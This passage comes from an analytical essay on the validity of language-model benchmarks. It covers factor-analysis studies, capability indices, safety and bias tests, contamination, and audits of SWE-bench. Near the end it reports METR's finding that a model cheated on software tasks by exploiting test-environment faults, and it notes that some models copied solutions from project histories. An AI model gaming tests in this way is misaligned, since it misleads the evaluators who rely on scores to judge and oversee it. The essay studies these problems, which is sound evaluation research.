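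Optimisation is also safe on average if the proxy is the expected value of the quantity given all the evidence. The proof by Aouad and colleagues uses this fact. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, a score of 60 implies an expected ability of only about 0.07. A buyer who ranked candidates by expected ability would choose someone with a more moderate score over the extreme scorers. But the buyer would need to know how often enormous errors occur, and a sample of ordinary candidates may not contain any.

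The effect of pressure on a score depends on how people raise it. If a teacher raises algebra scores only by teaching algebra, every *δᵢ* is zero and the pressure has worked as intended. The scores may then distinguish less well between pupils, like Strathern's upper second-class degrees, which makes them less useful as a measure but does not harm the pupils.

A flawed proxy may be safe to maximise if the agent's capabilities are limited. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent whose proxy contains a limited amount of information about the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a proxy does worse than one that ignores it, unless the amount of information is astronomical. But however small that amount is, some proxy exists that improves on current performance when maximised by an agent with limited enough capabilities. The paper calls this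 "Goldilocks' Law".

It is hard to know when to stop optimizing a proxy. Khalaf and colleagues' method requires examples with a known true reward, and Karwowski and colleagues' requires a limit on how far the proxy's direction can be from the true one. When the quantity is latent, the nearest substitute for this information is an indicator that nobody has used for training or selection. A developer can stop when the proxy keeps rising and this indicator doesn't, but each use of the indicator to choose between versions of a model puts it under some of the same pressure as the proxy.

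## What the common factor in language-model benchmarks measures

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks are supposed to measure different abilities. Since 2023 several groups have applied the factor model and related methods to these correlations, and most have found one dimension that accounts for much of the difference between models. Some researchers interpret this dimension as general ability, but it could instead reflect model size, since larger models do better at most things, or just be a convenient summary of the scores.

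### The early studies

In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 34 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks run from Stanford. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the fit was poor. The comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1, was 0.70, while psychologists usually look for at least 0.90. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be low, was 0.26, while the usual limit is 0.10. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few models. Comprehension explained the most variance and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, measured in parameters.

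Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. They first tried factors from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The structure that did fit had a general factor, on which every test loaded (0.81 on average), and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the scores. They called it "artificial general ability", after Spearman's general factor, and found that model size explained about a quarter of its variation.

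Ruan and colleagues, also in 2024, ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three explained 96.7%. They fitted the relationship between these three components and performance on harder tasks using only weaker models, then used it to predict how stronger models would do. These predictions were more accurate than those based on parameter counts or training compute.

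The 80% and 65.6% figures are not directly comparable, because a principal component also includes variance specific to each benchmark. Neither figure shows that the scores have a single cause, since Shalizi also got a large leading factor from random tables of positive correlations.

### Kearns's case that the factor is model size

Developers choose how many parameters a language model has, and that number predicts how the model will do on most tests. Psychologists know of no comparable setting for people. Kearns suspected that researchers who leave size out of a factor analysis will find it again as a factor and report it as a capability.

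To test this, Kearns used the results of 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. When its creators compiled this set of tasks, no language model had beaten the average human rater on any of them. One subtask requires the model to track objects as people swap them, and another requires it to detect sarcasm. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

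Kearns made two changes to the ordinary factor model. The first was to the scores. A score can't rise above 100%, and on multiple-choice questions even a very weak model gets some answers right by guessing. Scores therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, which a straight-line model fits badly. If *s* is the score and *c* the score expected from guessing, Kearns's transformation, apart from constants for each subtask, is

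*s*′ = log[(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *s*)].

On a subtask with two options, *c* is 0.5, so a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.81 to *s*′, almost as much as a rise from 60% to 70%, which adds 0.98.

The second change was to let size influence the factors. If *n* is the number of parameters, the model that Kearns describes is

*f* = *w* log *n* + *u*
*s*′ = *Lf* + *e*,

where *w* is the effect of size on each factor and *u* is the part of each factor that size doesn't explain. Kearns fitted five factors in each of four versions of the model: with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

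With neither change, one factor explained 72% of the subtasks' shared variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. A curve based on the logarithm of model size explained 47.4% of this factor's variation. With both changes, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first loaded most on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of things over several steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by leaving out model size.

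The other results make this hard to accept. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The transformation had therefore already broken up the dominant factor before size was added. The new factors also track size, with R² values of 0.379, 0.554 and 0.416. If tracking size makes a factor a stand-in for size, the second new factor is a better stand-in than the old one. Kearns's model also allows the factors to correlate, so there may still be a general factor above them, as in the later theories of human intelligence.

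A preliminary analysis in the same thesis also suggests that models of the same size differ across subtasks in general. When Kearns removed the effect of model size from every subtask and recalculated the correlations, their average fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The leading eigenvalue, which measures how much variance the largest single dimension captures, fell by only a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34.

Kearns also cites model fit as evidence. Including size improved two statistics that weigh fit against complexity, but made the measures of absolute fit slightly worse. Earlier research had already established that size helps to predict scores, and the two statistics would improve whenever it does, so their improvement doesn't show that the factor contains nothing besides size.

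In the last test, Kearns held out each subtask in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of models to fit how the held-out scores depended on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 with Kearns's factors and 1.473 with principal components, which Ruan and colleagues used. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. Predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.561. The capability estimates should not have predicted so much better than size if they were only a stand-in for it.

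Parameter count is a narrow measure of scale, since two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. A general factor could therefore still reflect scale in a wider sense. But even if the factor correlated perfectly with scale, it could still be a capability. Among children aged 5 to 15, a general factor mostly reflects age, yet the older children do know more words. Likewise, adding parameters may help make a model more capable. Kearns accepts that observational data can't show what causes what.

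### A general factor that remains after controlling for size

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and concluded that a strong general factor is real and stable. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks and compared six possible structures. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor *g* and on a second factor, *sₖ*, that is specific to benchmark *k*:

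P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₀*g* + *aₖsₖ* − *b*))).

Here *a*₀ and *aₖ* are the question's discriminations on the two factors, and *b* sets its difficulty. Given a held-out right answer and a held-out wrong one, this model would give the right one the higher probability 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a model with only a general factor.

They then estimated how each factor depends on size, allowing for differences in how people had trained and submitted the models. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor, and this estimate was very stable. Most of the specific factors barely changed with size, but the factor for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that relies heavily on knowledge, rose by 0.52. So when larger models do better on a reasoning benchmark, most of the improvement seems to come from whatever that benchmark shares with other benchmarks.

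The general factor rises with size in both studies, but their conclusions differ. Hardy and colleagues' conclusion is better supported, because they keep the general factor in their statistical model when they add size. But their analysis doesn't identify a cause either. Thomson's many small abilities would also produce a stable general factor, and more parameters might improve most of those abilities at once.

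Their statistical model also appears incomplete. Some pairs of questions remained correlated under every structure they tried, which violates local independence. When they shuffled questions at random into made-up benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the names of benchmarks correspond to real abilities. The language models aren't independent samples either, since many leaderboard entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few original models. A family with hundreds of copies can strongly influence the factors.

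The ranking by the general factor correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's ranking, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor. About 90% of the leaderboard's top 1% were still in the top 10% on the general factor. Hardy and colleagues attribute the changes to noise near the top. Selection on noise would produce some of these changes, but a model that is exceptionally good at one benchmark would also fall, because the general factor counts only what the benchmarks share.

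### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The leaderboard gave every model the same tests. Comparing models released years apart is harder, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks once most models score near 100%, and early models score close to zero on the new ones. Ho and colleagues addressed this in December 2025 with a method that the research organisation Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item in item response theory:

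expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A statistician estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from whatever scores exist.

Models that took both an old and a new benchmark link the two. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and the older one has a difficulty of 120. Model A scores 73% on the older benchmark, which puts its capability at 130, and 12% on the newer one, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 150. Model B has taken only the newer benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 160. B is therefore 30 points ahead of A and would score about 98% on the older benchmark, which it never took.

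The comparison depends heavily on the link. If A had scored 27% on the newer benchmark, that benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 140 and B's estimated capability would be 150. With many linking models, an error in one of them matters less. But if the linking models all did unusually well or badly on the new benchmark for the same reason, such as a testing procedure that didn't suit them, the capability estimates of all later models that depend on the link would shift by a similar amount.

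The claim that the best models gain 15 points a year is meaningful only if we know how much a point changes a score, because the scale's zero and unit are conventions. With a slope of 0.1, a gain of 15 points multiplies the odds of success by about 4.5. A model scoring 50% would reach 82% after one year, 95% after two and 99% after three.

Calling that progress steady assumes that multiplying the odds by a given factor represents the same amount of progress at every level. The scores can't confirm this, because an unevenly stretched scale would fit them just as well.

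The rate also depends on the slopes of new benchmarks. Suppose two models differ by 2 in the logarithm of the odds on a new benchmark. They are 20 points apart if its slope is 0.1, but only 10 if it is 0.2. That slope is estimated partly from models that also took older tests, and there may be few of them. An apparent change in the speed of progress could therefore be an error in estimating a slope. The claim also treats capability as one quantity throughout. If developers shifted their effort from general knowledge to programming, and new benchmarks shifted with them, the index could rise at the same rate while measuring a different mixture of abilities.

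Differences in testing procedure are another problem for any index that combines results from several sources. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and HELM on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They found that estimated ability shifted systematically between the two procedures. They use "ability" to mean only performance within a particular benchmark and procedure, and warn against treating it as a measure of intelligence or reasoning.

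### The best case for a single index

Even so, a single index can be useful for prediction. Suppose every pair of benchmarks correlates at *r*, and we average the standardised scores on *k* of them. The correlation between that average and one further benchmark is

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In Ilić and Gignac's sample the average correlation was 0.73. At that level, one benchmark would explain 53% of the variance in another, and the average of six would explain 69%. This calculation uses only the correlations, so it works equally well whether the scores have one cause, many small causes or nothing in common except model size. Evaluators can therefore use the index to forecast a new model's score on an untried benchmark without settling what the index measures.

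Ruan and colleagues' results support this use, although they used three components. A summary of scores on familiar benchmarks predicted performance on harder ones, even for models stronger than those in the original data. An index also makes people less likely to be misled by a fault in any one benchmark, provided that the others don't share it.

The index is less useful for choosing among the best models, because they differ little in general ability and their specific strengths matter more. A gain in one of these strengths can accompany a loss in another. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, models that used a chat template, a conversation format that usually goes with training to follow instructions, scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and 1.03 lower on the factor specific to a "soft reasoning" benchmark, though the second estimate was much less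 reliable. A buyer who saw only the general factor would miss both differences. Forecasting also depends on the old correlations holding for new models, and a change in training methods can alter them.

### Safety benchmarks

The argument for a single index depends on scores rising together, and on safety benchmarks they often don't. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with an item response model, then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

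Three benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests load on one end of the first factor, named refusal strictness, and a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful loads on the other. Two of the refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.89, and each correlates at about −0.7 with the benchmark of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would do very well on those two refusal benchmarks and very badly on the benchmark of harmless requests. Averaging these scores would partly cancel out the difference between a strict model and a permissive one.

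The second factor, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to strictness. The third, contextual harm, is less convincing. It depends mainly on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58. These are also the only two of the eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by searching the answers for particular strings of text, so the factor might reflect the scoring method. One version of the usual procedure for choosing the number of factors also gave two instead of three. There is strong evidence against a single safety ability, but weaker evidence for exactly three factors.

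A single safety benchmark may also combine several things. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse dangerous requests in the scores from HELM Safety, a public set of safety results. They followed Borsboom's definition of validity, so they first asked whether such a tendency exists. Four of the datasets seemed to target it, but on three of them models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had results from 81 models on 398 items. Of the items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

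Statistical models with one or more dimensions were fitted to 80% of the answers and used to predict the rest. The best one-dimensional model gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of about 72% across the held-out answers. A model with a separate dimension for each type of item gave them about 77%, and it did better in all five random splits of the data. So the HarmBench score measures more than one thing, at least for these language models.

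Most of the problem seems to come from the copyright items. The dimensions for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues note that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it, not on whether it recognises a request as harmful. When they removed these items, separating direct from contextual requests raised the probability only from about 75% to 76%. The one-dimensional model in that comparison did not allow for a minimum chance of passing each item. On the full set, allowing for one had improved the one-dimensional model about ten times as much as separating the two kinds of request did here. The case for two separate tendencies among the remaining items is therefore weak.

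Stewart and colleagues also tested measurement invariance between 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. After matching models on their overall refusal score, they found 13 items that models from one developer were more likely to pass. When they instead matched models on their score within each of the three types of item, only one such item remained. Matching on the overall score would produce such items if one developer's models were good at refusing copyright requests but worse at refusing others. They warn that matching on a narrower score can also hide real differences between developers, because that score comes from the same items they are testing.

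### The same questions in other languages

A translated benchmark is convenient for testing invariance because the questions are meant to be the same and the same models can answer every version. For *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages and a set of general knowledge questions in seven. They fitted separate item response models for each language and compared the results.

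Rankings of the mathematics problems by difficulty were moderately similar across languages, with an agreement of 0.54 on a scale from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was only about 0.18 for discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that separates them well in English may therefore separate them poorly in Swahili.

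Dhar and colleagues then looked for individual questions whose difficulty had changed relative to English. They used the questions with the most stable difficulty rankings as a reference, so that weaker overall performance in a language would not make every question look harder. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems they tested and 32% of the general knowledge questions had shifted in difficulty. In Swahili, 69% of the general knowledge questions had shifted. Across both sets, the average shift was large enough to change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

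Model rankings stayed fairly stable despite these changes. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the mathematics problems using results in one language, then tested that half in another. It ranked models almost as the full set did, with a typical correlation of about 0.95 for models whose results hadn't been used to choose the problems. Shifts in individual questions can cancel out or affect most models alike. A developer could therefore use a translated benchmark to rank models, but would have little reason to trust a comparison between one model's English and Swahili scores. Larger models may behave differently.

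### Tests made for humans

Researchers take their names for these factors, such as comprehension and reasoning, from the study of people. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue against interpreting a model's score on a human test as if it were a person's. A model might get a score without having the trait that the test measures in people. Psychologists use a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, to choose a test's items, estimate their loadings and check what the scores predict. A language model does not belong to that population, so the loadings and predictions may not hold for it.

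Researchers have given personality questionnaires to language models, found that a model's average scores resemble those of humans, and concluded that the model has a human-like personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages on the Big Five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. The questionnaire balances statements such as "I am outgoing" with reverse-scored statements such as "I am quiet". A model that strongly agrees with both gets 5 for one and 1 for the other, for an average of 3. Any other constant answer also averages 3, which is close to the human figures. Some of the larger models do seem to give the same answer to everything, so the resemblance is poor evidence of a personality.

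This objection is less damaging to tests of ability. A model can't do well on a mathematics examination by repeating one answer, and if it solves new competition problems, it has solved them whether or not they were written for humans. But schools learn what to expect of a pupil with a high score from experience with other pupils, and those expectations may not hold for a model. Sühr and colleagues give the example of sixth-graders who sit an undergraduate mathematics examination. Differences in their scores might mostly reflect how good they were at secretly looking up answers on a phone.

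Sühr and colleagues accept that researchers could recalibrate human tests for models instead of writing new ones. Factor studies are one way to begin, and early results give some support to their position, since Ilić and Gignac could not fit the human structure they started from. Freiesleben, who proposes building benchmarks around the same theory of human abilities, could reply that nobody designed the leaderboard's tests to measure those abilities separately. To test that reply, researchers would need benchmarks designed to do so and a sample in which near-copies of a few models don't dominate the correlations.

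## Benchmark scores that rise without the capability

The factor studies looked for what benchmark scores have in common and took the scores as given. But even a new benchmark can be a poor measure of the ability it is named after, and it can get worse as developers try to score well on it.

### Poor measures that nobody has gamed

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model screened these for relevance, which left 522. Then 29 experts chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, such as how it defined what its benchmark measured and where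 the test items came from.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the experts judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, leaving only about 41% of the papers with a definition that most people in the field would accept. If a paper doesn't define "reasoning", for example, readers have little except the score to judge by, which makes surrogation more likely.

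Many papers also used items chosen for convenience. In 12.3% of them, all the items came from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0% some of the items did. Only 17.1% used any items drawn at random from a defined range of tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model would do with larger numbers.

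Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose again that a model solves 90% of 500 problems. If the problems are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about ±2.6 points. Another model that scores 92% may therefore be no better.

These percentages are approximate because they depend on the experts' judgement. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even so, only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did.

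### A bias test that rewards careful reading

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) consists of multiple-choice questions about people. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. If the model answers "John", this counts as a sign of gender bias.

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues that a bias test that rewards the neutral answer can misjudge models in both directions, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. A biased model that recognizes the trick question will choose the neutral answer and pass, while an unbiased model that misreads the question will pick one of the names and fail.

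A simple model of the test shows how far accuracy and bias can come apart. Let *r* be the chance that a language model notices that information is missing, and let *b* be the chance that it picks the stereotyped name when it doesn't notice. Then

P(correct) = *r*
P(stereotyped answer) = (1 − *r*)*b*.

The bias, *b*, does not affect accuracy. A biased model with *r* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.95 scores 98%, while an unbiased one with *r* = 0.70 and *b* = 0.50 scores 70%. We can distinguish the models by their errors, since 95% of the first model's errors follow the stereotype and only half of the second's do. But the first model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 questions, and a model that always noticed the gap in the passage would make none, even if it preferred John whenever it had to choose someone for a job. Accuracy would carry some information about bias if strong stereotypes made a model more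 likely to overlook the gap.

BBQ has a separate bias score, but Desai, Truong, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that developers report accuracy more often, and that accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or problems with answer formats had distorted the rankings. They then checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly.

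BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Ignoring sign, its average correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This result alone doesn't show that BBQ measures reasoning. Most capability benchmarks correlate with one another, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before making the comparison. The other bias benchmarks also agree poorly among themselves, so even a sound test of bias might not correlate with them. The explanation that BBQ measures reasoning is convincing because of how its questions are worded. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more with other tests of the same thing than with any group of capability benchmarks, so the method doesn't reclassify every benchmark as a capability test.

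Another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, may penalise knowledge. Models have to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, gender, age and education, and they score lower if their predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequalities may show larger differences. Model rankings on this test correlated negatively with rankings on knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than the one with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

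A benchmark's design sometimes influenced how it ranked models more than its subject did. BBQ's gender questions ranked models more like its race questions than like another benchmark's gender questions. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring method predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. This problem is why Campbell and Fiske asked for the same construct to be measured by different methods.

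Benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" also separate capabilities less than they seem to. Desai and colleagues fitted an item response model to pairs of benchmarks, once with a single ability for both and once with a separate ability for each. They tested how often each version gave a held-out right answer a higher probability than a held-out wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this rate by 1.6 percentage points for two reasoning benchmarks, but by only 1.1 points for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. A model's "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores may therefore measure much the same thing, which fits the strong common factor found in other studies.

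### Contamination

One way that scores can rise without a matching rise in ability is contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), summarizing earlier research, explains that this material may be the test itself, a paraphrase that a search for matching text will miss, or part of another dataset derived from the benchmark. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, since web pages that discuss a popular test can end up in any large collection of text.

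Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without training it on the answers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that rates documents by their similarity to a benchmark's examples. A simple program learns to recognise the most similar documents, searches a much larger collection for others like them, and keeps the top 10% of the text for training. This resembles the tutoring on similar items that people still debated after Texarkana. The score will rise more than the ability if the chosen documents mostly teach the model the phrasing of the benchmark's questions.

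Choosing between research methods can have a similar effect. If researchers keep only the techniques that do well on one popular benchmark, their methods will come to suit that benchmark especially well, even if no model has seen its answers. Bean and colleagues compare this to using the same validation set too many times.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Its creators took problems that volunteers had already solved in 12 public Python projects. A model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Some tests check the repair, and others check that nothing else has broken.

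The original set had many faulty problems, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the set, with three engineers for each. The 500 problems kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to report progress. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark.

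The auditors examined the 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked problems that were hard for o3. But those 82 problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty.

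In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description given to the model. In one problem, the original repair added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests required that name, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. In one of these, the original repair fixed three faults and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

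These faults make scores too low, but contamination makes them too high. OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

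To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models from different developers about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the original repairs and could vary its prompts. In the strongest cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of the answer. All three models reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the problem's description, for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, reproduced the new code and its line numbers.

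OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in software development. That goes further than the evidence. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't estimate how many points they owed to it. Suppose that 16.4% of the problems are impossible without inside knowledge, and that a model solves a share *a* of the sound problems and recalls what it needs for a share *m* of the faulty ones. Its score is then

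0.836*a* + 0.164*m*.

With *a* = 0.90 and *m* = 0, the score is 75%. If the model recalls the hidden details for a third of the faulty problems, its score rises to about 81%. It would also reach about 81% with no recall if it solved 97% of the sound problems. Either change, or a mixture of the two, could produce a rise like the one from 74.9% to 80.9%. A score above 83.6% would require some recall or lucky guesses.

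### SWE-bench Pro

In the February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found less contamination in it, and no model had reproduced a complete original repair word for word. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit of this benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two separate groups reviewed them. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

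Some tests had the same faults as before, such as requiring unstated details. Others were too lenient and would accept an incomplete repair. The engineers gave leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the researchers with agents did so in 4.1%.

Broken tasks alone can't explain the rise, because the same tasks were broken at the start of the eight months. The models must have changed, and much of the change may have been real improvement, but the final score is too high for that to be the only explanation. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks has passed 587 of them. If the researchers are right that 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model has passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it has passed at least 105. Lenient tests were the main fault in about 30 tasks on the first count and 69 on the second, so the model must also have passed some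 tasks with other main faults. On those tasks, it may have guessed what the project's maintainers wanted, remembered it or found it somewhere.

The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

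The share of broken tasks is less certain than the agreement between OpenAI's two reviews suggests, because both started from the same 286 suspicious tasks and could not find faults in tasks that the filter had missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that judged between 15% and 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimates, but it doesn't include tasks that are too easy to pass.

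### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also raise its score by cheating during the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is how long it takes skilled people. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow.

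The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

A model that attempts ten long tasks, solving four honestly, failing two and cheating on four, has a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if evaluators exclude the attempts in which it cheated. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks are longer than its time horizon under the first rule but not under the other two.

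Each rule also relies on a doubtful assumption about capability. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, although it may not have tried. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding those attempts would be fair if the model cheated on tasks at random, but it may have cheated most on the tasks it found hardest.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Even the lowest estimate depends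 on METR having detected the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was reasonable, but OpenAI developed the model, and other benchmarks may have some of the same faults.

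### The case for trusting rankings

These cases all concern how high a score is, but people often use benchmarks only to find out which model is better, and that comparison can be right even if every score is wrong. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, has developed this defence of benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he accepts the Goodhart effect, acknowledging that competition encourages gaming and that test results give a skewed picture of what models can do.

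The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers classified them far better than its rivals, which started the boom in deep learning. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, models that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on many other datasets, even though researchers spent years competing on the same pictures.

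Researchers tested this further with ImageNot, a dataset they built from noisy web material to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. The institute concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

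The algebra of two scores shows when this should work. If models A and B have abilities *Q*ₐ and *Q*ᵦ, and the benchmark misses these by *E*ₐ and *E*ᵦ, then

*S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ = (*Q*ₐ − *Q*ᵦ) + (*E*ₐ − *E*ᵦ).

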